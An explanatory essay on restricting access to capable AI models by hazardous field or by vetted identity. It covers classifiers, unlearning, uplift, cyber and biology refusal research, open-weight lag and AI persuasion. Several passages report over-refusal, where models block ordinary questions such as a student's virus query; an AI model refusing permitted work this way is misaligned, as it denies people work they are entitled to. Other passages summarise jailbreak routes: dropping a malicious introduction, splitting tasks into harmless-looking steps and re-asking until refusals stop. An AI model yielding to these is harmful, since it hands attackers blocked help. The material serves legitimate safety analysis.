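# Gating AI access by capability domain or by user identity

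## Two ways to restrict access to a powerful AI model

Most restrictions on access to very capable AI models follow one of two patterns. Under domain gating, everyone may use the model, but the developer blocks its help in specified hazardous fields, such as breaking into computer systems or making pathogens more dangerous. Under identity gating, only users the developer has vetted may use the model, and everyone else gets a weaker one. Both patterns aim to keep malicious users from causing mass harm, but they differ in what other users lose access to.

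Suppose a new model can read a thousand pages of contracts and find the clause that will cost money in year six, teach university statistics, and discover unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. The developer opens it to everyone but blocks its use for cyberattacks and dangerous biology. A finance official in a mid-sized city, about to renegotiate the city's waste contract, can use the model without restriction to check the contractor's cost figures, forecast what the city would pay under each offer and rehearse the negotiation. A biology student can get his statistics explained, but a question about how a virus assembles its shell may be blocked even when any textbook answers it. A penetration tester, whom organisations pay to attack their own systems and report the weak points, can have the model schedule the job and draft the report, but not write the exploit.

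Suppose the developer instead reserves the same model for fifty vetted organisations, most of them large software and infrastructure companies. The tester can use all of the model's skills if her employer is on the list, and none if she works alone. The student and the official have to use last year's public model, although neither wanted to attack anything. The official is worse off than the student, because the waste contractor may belong to a group on the list and could then negotiate with better advice than the city can buy. The contractor would then have advisory power, which is the advantage a person or group gains from better AI advice than others can get.

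A vetted exception can solve the tester's problem under domain gating without affecting the official. It gives an approved user permission to use a skill that a domain gate withholds from others. The tester proves who she is and who hired her, and the developer gives her access to cyber skills while still blocking dangerous biology.

| Scheme | Who gets general reasoning, planning and analysis | Who gets the hazardous skills |
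|---|---|---|
| Domain gating | Everyone | Nobody outside the developer |
| Domain gating with vetted exceptions | Everyone | Approved users, each in a named field |
| Identity gating | Vetted users only | Vetted users only |

A vetted exception also involves an identity check, so it is easy to confuse with identity gating. But a user who fails the check for an exception is denied access to only one field, whereas identity gating would deny them the entire model.

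Schemes in use combine the two approaches. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched a single model in June 2026 under two sets of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small vetted group. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a scheme closer to pure identity gating, which sorts AI systems into three tiers. The lowest tier, for learning, allows anonymous use. The middle tier, for research and experiment, requires registration. The top tier admits only vetted organisations with approved purposes and logs everything they do. Access narrows as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm rise. The proposal also warns against locking down systems that pose little risk. But each tier applies to a whole system, so if a model is dangerous in one field, only vetted organisations can use it, even for unrelated work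 such as contract analysis.

### What a gate acts on

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between the units of a neural network. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of producing the weights. Over weeks or months, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the weights until the network has learned a broad base of information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it needs far less computing power. Developers use it to fit a model to a purpose, but anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo a restriction.

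Both kinds of gating mostly depend on hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, cannot protect its safeguards as well as those of a hosted model. Some restrictions can still work after a model is downloaded. A developer can release weights that lack a skill, though fine-tuning may restore it, or it can lock the skill inside the file. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes open-weight models that expose only general capabilities until an authorised user applies a secret key.

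Hosting a model does not make restrictions on it permanent either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months. While that pattern lasts, both kinds of gate on a hosted model only delay access to its capabilities.

A developer can put a domain gate around the model or inside it. A gate around the model is usually a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and flags those in a withheld field. The service then refuses or passes the request to a weaker fallback model. Domain gates can fail in two ways. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and sometimes rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps is enough. Over-refusal is blocking a legitimate request, such as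 a student's question about a virus, because it resembles a harmful one. Stricter settings generally reduce successful jailbreaks but block more legitimate requests.

Gates inside the model limit its knowledge or abilities. Data filtering excludes material on a hazardous field from the training data. Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability from a finished model. A removable module is a part of the network trained to hold one field's knowledge, so that the developer can switch it off. With all three, a successful jailbreak should expose little hazardous ability, whereas a classifier leaves that ability intact in the model.

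*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) formally describes what a domain gate should deliver. It numbers the areas of a model's competence from 1 to N, where 1 is the general core and the others are restricted fields. A capability profile is the set S of areas that a given deployment may cover. Every profile must contain 1, so four restricted fields give 2⁴, or sixteen, possible profiles. Domain gating gives the public S = {1}, and a penetration tester with a vetted exception gets {1, cyber}. Identity gating gives listed users the full set and everyone else the empty set, which falls outside the formalism because it does not contain 1. The paper's ideal is a separately trained model for each profile, without the capabilities its users should not have. This is too expensive at the scale of the largest models, so developers look for approximations.

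Which fields belong behind the gate depends on uplift: how much a model raises a user's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what they could use otherwise. Written out,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with everything else available).

A skill is hazardous when its misuse could cause mass harm, and the standard examples are building exploits and enhancing pathogens. A fact that a search engine returns in seconds gives almost no uplift, however alarming its subject. Uplift also depends on what people can do without the gated model. When an open-weight model becomes able to write a certain kind of exploit, a gated model that writes the same exploit provides less uplift than before, even if it hasn't changed. A list of withheld skills can therefore go out of date while still restricting honest users as much as before.

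### From structured access to control by field

In 2019 OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it thought they were less able to produce convincing fake news. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes this method as very imprecise because the smaller models were worse at nearly everything. With GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights on its own servers, approved users individually and classified their intended uses. It treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged social media posts case by case.

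Shevlane built a general theory on this example. Structured access means a controlled, arm's-length interaction in which a user can work with an AI system without getting the information needed to rebuild it. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He argues that releasing only some information about a model fails because no amount of disclosure lets people do only the good things. He cites DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that tended to give offensive replies, which was published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with the release alone, but those who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction.

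Shevlane describes two kinds of control on access to an AI system. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Shevlane divides use controls into software-level and procedural ones, which introduces the choice between restricting access by domain and by identity. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could use a software-level control, such as removing medical text from the training data. It could instead use a procedural control, leaving the model unchanged and refusing access to anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Removing the text deprives every user of the medical knowledge, including nurses and worried parents. Refusing access to some applicants preserves that knowledge for other users, but it works only as well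 as the vetting, and applicants can lie about their purposes.

In cybersecurity, the idea is called differential access, which means arranging who gets which abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer can do this with controls on the model's general functionality or with controls on its cyber skills alone. General controls include capping the number of requests, the length of text the model takes in, or the computing it spends on an answer, and denying it long-term memory. Cyber controls determine whether the model may operate network-analysis software or a command line, and whether a classifier lets exploit requests through. The general controls are easier to build and also reduce risk in biology, but they are crude. A cap on text length that hampers an attacker working through a large codebase also prevents a city official from loading a thousand-page document. Controls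 on cyber skills alone would avoid this problem, but some of them still needed research when the distinction was drawn in 2025.

A developer can also reverse domain gating by giving defenders a narrow model that is good at security work and little else. The model will not help a criminal who obtains it to develop a pathogen, but it also will not help anyone with ordinary work such as a waste contract.

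### What domain gating has to achieve

The case for domain gating depends on a technical claim and a political one. The technical claim is that a developer can restrict access to one field without restricting the rest. But most of the knowledge in question is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Roland and colleagues point out that making vaccines draws on much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and that the same understanding of computer security can be used to defend a system or attack it. A restriction broad enough to stop attackers will also block some of the people who write patches. How many it blocks is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between biology and software.

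The political argument for domain gating is that sharing the unrestricted capabilities spreads advisory power. The most important kinds of advice here are strategic help, which covers planning, negotiating, forecasting and choosing between courses of action, and epistemic help, which covers finding out what is true by weighing evidence, checking claims and explaining why experts disagree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the effects of both could be enormous. It imagines strategic AI that plays a user's adversaries off against one another, finds loopholes in rules and simulates thousands of plans. It also expects epistemic systems that check arguments in real time and forecast better than the best humans. It leaves open whether such help will go only to the heads of AI companies, to influential groups within one country, or to practically everyone. The essay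 favours wide access while withholding particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons, which is domain gating in outline. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* likewise urges AI projects to share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders so that no small group has sole access to superhuman strategic help.

Shevlane argues that making a tool widely available does not by itself even out power. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but it is police officers who may lawfully use them. Similarly, an employee cannot turn AI surveillance software on the boss. Shevlane also distinguishes the freedom to use a technology from a say in the rules for its use, and open access gives people only the freedom. The handcuffs argument is strong for tools that are useless without legal authority or large private datasets, but weaker for advice. The city official already has the contract and the authority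 to negotiate, but she lacks the analysis. Someone with no part in any negotiation would gain less from the same model.

### Why the choice comes early

Starting with a short list of vetted users and widening it once safeguards improve may mean widening it too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons, all of which assume that AI will compress decades of progress into a few years. People seeking power could entrench themselves using AI of middling ability, well before superintelligence exists. More capable AI could not then restore the balance, because those people would control it. At that pace, even a few months' lead could be enormously useful. Agreement on sharing power also gets harder with time. Rivals who do not yet know which of them will win can all prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, which gives them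 a reason to commit to sharing that the winner will no longer have once the outcome is known.

The essay makes this last argument about rival states, but the argument also applies to access rules. A bank or ministry that does not know whether it will be on the list has reason to want general advice open to all, but much less reason once it is on the list.

This argument has some force even without an intelligence explosion. If open-weight models trail by several months, a reserved model gives its users several months of advice that nobody else can match. The delay keeps exploits from attackers, but it also keeps the city official from getting that analysis before signing a waste contract that may run for ten years.

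## Deciding which cyber and biology skills to withhold

A developer that opens its model to everyone except in hazardous fields has to decide where those fields begin. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions that stop harmful uses almost always hinder some beneficial ones too, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff. They give the example of a rule against any text about violence, which would also stop a model from analysing violent fiction.

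Where possible, they prefer to limit the damage after someone misuses a system or to punish the person responsible, because those measures interfere less with everyone else. They think withholding a skill makes most sense when the potential harm is very large, when those measures would not be enough, or when the developer can target the restriction narrowly. Help with engineering a pandemic pathogen is the clearest case, since punishing the culprit does not end a pandemic. The case is less clear for many cyberattacks, because victims can often restore their systems and software makers can patch the flaw.

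A developer can work out the boundary in five steps:

1. Name the harm. "Cybersecurity" is only a subject. "Someone without training shuts down a hospital's computers" is a harm, and it tells the developer which requests matter.
2. Estimate the model's uplift for that harm.
3. Estimate the legitimate use lost: who else asks for the same help, how often, and what happens when they don't get it.
4. Check what people could use instead, including open-weight models, other companies' models and textbooks.
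5. Write the rule down with examples on both sides of it, then test it on requests that nobody used in drafting it.

In rough terms, withholding a skill is worthwhile when

people who would attempt the harm × uplift × harm if one succeeds > legitimate requests blocked × average value of each.

Nobody can fill in these numbers precisely, and the uplift is especially hard to pin down in biology.

### How much a model adds

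By December 2025, models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. But growing a virus also takes practical skill, and a good written protocol may not be much use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

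*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this directly. Novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from language models and some without. The researchers preregistered the trial, and the investigators did not know which group a participant was in. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the models produced no statistically significant uplift overall, but there were signs of some uplift on individual subtasks and intermediate progress.

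The null result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Most attempts at the whole workflow failed in both groups, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. The participants were also novices, so the result is a poor guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist. The models dated from mid-2025 and were more than a year old by October 2026. The trial is still evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a chatbot can turn any determined amateur into a competent virologist, at least for models of that time.

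Developers have restricted access to biology capabilities without waiting for a positive trial. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it applied strong safeguards because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach its higher threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. These precautionary decisions may well be right given the size of the possible harm, but they rest mainly on tests of models' knowledge.

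Uplift is easier to study in cybersecurity because researchers can run the attack itself on a simulated network. AISI reports that models could complete only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 but began completing expert-level ones, which typically require ten years of experience, in 2025. But a simulated network with no one defending it is easier to attack than a real bank's network.

### Why a rule by topic fails in cybersecurity

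Blocking harmful hacking requests by topic is difficult because the same topic includes defensive work. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with four versions of a request to scan a private codebase. In the mildest, the user asks the model to look for syntax errors. In the second, the user asks it to look for common security vulnerabilities. In the third, the user also wants an exploit for any vulnerability it finds, and in the fourth, the model must then search the internet for targets and attack them. A topic ban broad enough to block the last two would probably also block the search for vulnerabilities, which defenders routinely run to find and fix flaws.

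Classifying requests by attack technique is not enough to decide which ones to refuse. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the methods attackers use, puts two of the paper's examples in the same category: making a script run whenever a user logs in to Windows, and making software load whenever a certain Cisco network device starts up. System administrators set up Windows login scripts fairly often, and antivirus software is likely to detect abuse. The Cisco request is rarer and takes expert knowledge, and detection on such devices is weaker. A sensible policy might therefore refuse the Cisco request but allow the Windows one.

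A developer also can't rely on what users say they intend. The researchers asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, copy them and erase the activity logs. All three refused when the request had an openly malicious introduction, but complied when the same actions were requested without it. An attacker can therefore avoid such a refusal by leaving out the introduction.

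### Judging a request by its content

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose rating each request on five dimensions and ignoring its stated purpose. They developed the dimensions with security experts, who wrote sample requests, rated them, and looked for pairs that got the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers.

Offensive Action Contribution is the share of an attack the model would carry out, from almost none to nearly all of it. Offensive Risk is the expected harm if the user is an attacker, accounting for how far it could spread, whether anyone would notice and whether the victim could undo it. Technical Complexity is the level of expertise the answer shows, from a layperson's to that of a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Defensive Benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security. Expected Frequency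 for Legitimate Users is how often honest users make the request.

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer would help an attacker, and risk covers how much harm a successful attack would do. Complexity also matters for defence, because an expert answer is most useful to a small organisation that has no expert. The defensive benefit is spread across many ordinary users, while a small share of attacks causes most of the harm.

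The experts rated the cloud-storage request as a meaningful contribution to an attack, with medium risk and low to moderate complexity. They thought it had limited defensive benefit, and they expected few honest users to search every storage area for passwords and then delete the logs. The request therefore looks suspicious even without the malicious introduction.

Linder and colleagues sketch three policies that use the ratings to decide what to refuse, and these often lead to different decisions on the same request. The strictest allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It refuses a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest more secure ones because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though the request has significant defensive benefit and almost no offensive use. The other two policies allow it. The paper recommends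 none of the three, and describes the strictest as certain to block many useful defensive requests.

A rating scheme also offers more than two responses. In 2024, Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* listed options between allowing and refusing, such as allowing a request while monitoring the user, or allowing it after the user verifies their identity. The company suggested requiring verification for requests above a certain level of complexity. Anyone can look up what an undergraduate course teaches, and most people who need expert techniques work for known organisations that can vouch for them. Irregular also suggested taking account of time, so that a model might refuse to write an exploit for a flaw published yesterday but agree once most systems should have the patch.

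One serious weakness of the framework is that people rated the requests by hand, while a live service would need software to do it. Experts disagreed about some ratings, and the authors call the one for legitimate frequency highly subjective and think it should come from usage data. The more important weakness is that the framework considers each request separately, so an attacker can divide a job into pieces that each look harmless. Attackers did this with Anthropic's models in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The authors accept that a developer would also have to look for patterns across requests.

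### How BioTIER divides biology

BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a comparable scheme for biology. Marshall and colleagues divide its 542 prompts, written by fifteen specialists with doctorates, into three sets according to who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Examples of what it covers | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining dangerous pathogens, making them spread better or escape immunity, evading checks on DNA orders | Nobody except researchers testing the safeguards |
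| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | General virus engineering, measuring and repeatedly growing viruses, isolating pathogens from the environment | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Virus structure, epidemiology, how vaccines work, ordinary laboratory techniques, cell biology | Everyone |

The paper also calls for developers to remove the first set's material from training data. The third set includes subjects that sound alarming, such as the history of biological weapons programmes, to check whether a model can discuss them without refusing. The biology student's question about how a virus assembles its shell would belong in the third set, so a model that blocks it has made a mistake by this standard.

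The researchers put the prompts to 52 models, ten times each, between April and July 2026. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent of the prompts in the two restricted sets, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent, the highest rate of any model. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the unrestricted set, which contains questions that everyone should be able to ask, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. Its mistaken refusals, and those of Claude Opus 4.7, the next most restrictive model, clustered in subjects close to the boundary between unrestricted and restricted material.

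More caution does not always affect a model's score on unrestricted prompts this much. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of the restricted prompts when the researchers first tested it and 73.5 per cent in July, while its score on the unrestricted set changed by at most about two percentage points. It still answered about a quarter of the restricted prompts. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent over a similar period. A developer that tests its rule only at launch could miss changes of this size.

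BioTIER also found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance set, and even the four strictest answered most of them. The paper does not name the theme, for safety reasons.

A high refusal score does not prove that a model is safe. The researchers recorded whether a model gave the requested information, but not whether it was correct or useful. They didn't try jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English. The unrestricted prompts are also generally shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, so a high score on them is limited evidence that a model will help with detailed, practical laboratory work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or compare them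 across models.

### Why biology is easier to divide

Harmful work is easier to separate from ordinary work in biology than in cybersecurity. Only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical articles concern obtaining or enhancing dangerous pathogens, and a nurse, a brewer or a cancer researcher could go a whole career without needing that knowledge. In cybersecurity, defenders use attackers' methods every day. Irregular cites Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a toolkit for running exploits, as programs that both sides use regularly. Whether running an exploit is lawful usually depends on whether the system's owner has given permission, which a model cannot verify from the request.

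The difference between cyber and biology is one of degree. More than a third of the prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the public, according to BioTIER, belong to the dual-use set, which is ordinary work for some scientists. The set includes templates for the safety documents that laboratories have to write, and methods for giving animals a severe human disease to study it. Virologists are in much the same position as penetration testers, but far fewer people in the rest of biology need the same help.

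### Sorting six requests

Applying the two schemes to six common kinds of request gives the following result.

| Request | Sensible default | Where reasonable rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Patching code | Open to all | Whether to refuse changes to systems whose failure would do serious damage |
| Explaining a published flaw | Open to all | How much detail to give before most systems have the patch |
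| Building a working exploit | Vetted users | Whether old, widely patched flaws should be open to all |
| Vaccine design | Principles open to all, work on dangerous viruses for vetted users | Where general design ends and virus engineering begins |
| Culturing a common microbe | Open to all | Whether the same help should cover isolating unknown microbes from the environment |
| Enhancing a pathogen | Nobody | Whether any vetted laboratory should have an exception |

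Most of the practical disagreement concerns exploits and vaccines. For example, a penetration tester might ask for an exploit against a five-year-old flaw in a client's web server. On the content-based dimensions, the answer would provide much of what an attack requires, but it could also show the client whether the server is still exposed. A permissive developer might allow it because the flaw is old and the patch is widely available. A stricter developer would ask the tester for proof of her contract, because attackers use old flaws against organisations that never install patches. Both positions are defensible, and the choice depends on how many organisations leave such flaws unpatched and how many testers would be turned away.

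Vaccine design requests fall into all three BioTIER sets. Anyone should be able to ask how different types of vaccine work. A request for help defending a proposal for a vaccine against the 1918 influenza strain belongs in the dual-use set, and the benchmark includes a very similar prompt. But a vaccine designer may also want to predict which mutations would let a virus escape immunity. BioTIER puts that request in the set to be refused to everyone, because the same predictions would help someone engineer such a virus. A rule to allow vaccine research would let these requests through, while a rule to block virus engineering would stop much of the research. A written rule therefore needs worked examples as well as category names.

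### What people can use instead

Withholding a skill achieves little if people can get it elsewhere. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing some intrusion with other tools and a 40 per cent chance with a hosted model. The hosted model's uplift is the difference, 30 percentage points. If an open-weight model then appears that gives him a 35 per cent chance, the hosted model's uplift falls to 5 points.

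In biology, substitutes for a strict model are easy to find. By the researchers' count, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts, and consulting five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues call this threat "model shopping", in which a malicious user only needs to find the most capable model that will answer. The finding shows that one developer's refusals can do little by themselves, but it somewhat overstates the danger. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older and weaker model, and nobody scored its answers for accuracy, so a strict developer may still be withholding better help than the substitutes provide.

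Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which developers offer only as a hosted service. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its index of general capability, having earlier put it at three. For cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, compares a leading Chinese open-weight model with earlier American ones in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest figure, from October 2026, is for that model's successor and appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

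| Measured by | Open-weight model | Gap overall | Gap on cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | 4 months | Not given |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not given | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Not given | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the rise from July to October does not show that the gap is widening. Even within AISI's study, the gap depended on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about twenty hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer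 of them.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some companies hosting open-weight models run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

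These substitutes are also cheap and barely restricted. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts with a weaker model may not need the best one.

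### How long withholding a skill buys time

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, in Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing exploits. Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it withheld the weights for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view because it sells competing models, but AISI's findings on the missing safeguards also support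 it.

Two weeks is very little time to patch the world's software, but the delay created by the closed developers is longer. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it has recorded in two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models took four to seven months to catch up, they would reach that level between August and November. Epoch AI's measurement implies that GLM-5.3 launched at about the level of January or February, six to seven months earlier and before the jump. AISI warns that the past gap does not predict how quickly open-weight models will reproduce the April advances.

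Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can keep strong offensive cyber skills from malicious users any longer. That is persuasive as a long-term forecast, but a delay of several months can still help if the developer doesn't withhold the skill from defenders as well. Defenders can use this time, which AISI calls preparation time, to find and patch flaws with the closed model before attackers have an equally good tool. The delay helps a cloud provider that updates its servers every day much more than a hospital whose equipment runs on software that nobody maintains.

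Because no one can patch the human body in six months, a delay in biology helps only if governments use it for slower measures, such as tighter checks on DNA orders or better detection of outbreaks. Even after the knowledge becomes available, though, a weapon-maker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, some of which authorities can control. Neither the cyber figures nor a general index such as Epoch AI's shows how quickly open-weight models gain the particular skills in BioTIER's most dangerous set. AISI says that its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities.

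A developer could therefore write an expiry condition into its cyber rules. It could withhold only exploits harder than the best open-weight model can write, and rerun the comparison whenever a new open-weight model appears. The penetration tester would get routine exploits without any check once attackers could produce them anyway, and would need approval only for more advanced ones. Some attackers would gain from the convenience of a hosted model, so the developer might wait a few months after each comparison before relaxing the rule. The same condition would be harder to justify for the most dangerous biology, where a single wrong judgement about what people can already do could do far more harm than delaying honest researchers.

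## Deciding whether strategy, persuasion and AI research should be open to all

Domain gating leaves help with strategy, persuasion and AI research open to everyone. But a model that can plan a contract negotiation for a city official may also be able to plan a coup. A model that explains a policy well can change people's votes, and one that helps with AI research can help build another model that has no gates. A developer should first check whether these skills are safe to leave open.

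### Planning help for a coup, a fraud or a war

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers come to expect them to succeed. Nobody wants to fight on the losing side, so officers who prefer the old government will still go along with the new one if they think everyone else has. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce a believable victory, or they gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way, because the other soldiers don't know how many of their colleagues also oppose the coup.

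In an executive coup, an elected leader spends several years removing the limits on his own power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela.

A good strategic adviser could help with either kind of coup by working out whom to approach first, which announcement people would believe and how opponents would respond. None of this requires an exploit or a pathogen, and people with lawful jobs ask very similar questions.

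| Question put to the model | Lawful user | Harmful user |
|---|---|---|
| Which officials would carry out a disputed order, and which would object? | A government lawyer checking that safeguards against abuse would hold | A president planning to defy a court |
| Which payments could leave this company without a second signature? | The company's auditor | Someone planning to send it false invoices |
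| How would the neighbouring country respond in the first two days of an attack? | A defence ministry planning how to deter one | A government planning to launch one |

In cybersecurity, a developer can often judge a request by its content, because a working exploit is more dangerous than a patch. Harmful and harmless requests for strategic help rarely differ in content this way. A lobbyist trying to pass a recycling bill needs a list of undecided legislators, and so does a president trying to abolish term limits. A ban on all strategic help would stop both of them.

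### When equal advice protects people and when it fails

One answer to this worry is that rivals and overseers can get the same help. If a contractor uses a model to hide a price rise in a long contract, the city official can use it to find the clause. This works well when a contest is slow and each side can see what the other is doing, as is often the case in executive coups. Davidson worries that plotters could control powerful AI and deny similar systems to their opponents, gaining an edge in years of political manoeuvring. If the model is public, opposition parties and journalists can use it to work out what a dull-looking change to court procedure would allow.

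Equal access to AI advice doesn't address Davidson's other worry, that a leader could replace reluctant officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him. A government with a robot army could still defeat an opposition that had excellent advice.

Giving both sides the same advice also protects people less when the attacker can surprise the defender. An auditor and a fraudster may use the same model, but the fraudster chooses which invoice to falsify and in which month, while the auditor has to think of checking it. A large company could have a model check every invoice, but a small charity might only ask about the false one after the money had gone.

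A first mover may also win before others can coordinate, even if a model gives them accurate information. Suppose an officer hears on the radio that the army has taken power, then checks with a model and learns that the plotters probably control only a tenth of it. He still doesn't know whether his colleagues will resist, so his safest choice may be to stay quiet. By the time the officers find out what the others think, the new government may control the army.

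Some harms also can't be undone, so stopping most attacks isn't always enough. If good advice let defenders stop nineteen out of twenty attempts at invoice fraud, that would be an excellent result, because insurance could cover the twentieth. The same success rate would be terrible against attempts to start a nuclear war.

These cases show that giving everyone strategic help has real risks, but not that limiting it to vetted users would be safer. Heads of government and generals are the people best placed to stage a coup or start a war, and they would probably be among the first to pass a developer's vetting.

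It is also unclear how much current models would add to a capable plotter's chances. When the interviewer asked how much of the relevant ability AI already had, Davidson first discussed studies of persuasion, which is much easier to measure than strategy.

### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. These conversations typically lasted fourteen minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

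The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

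| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with the unrelated chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

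The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

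The fourth experiment tested whether people would also donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any amount of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.
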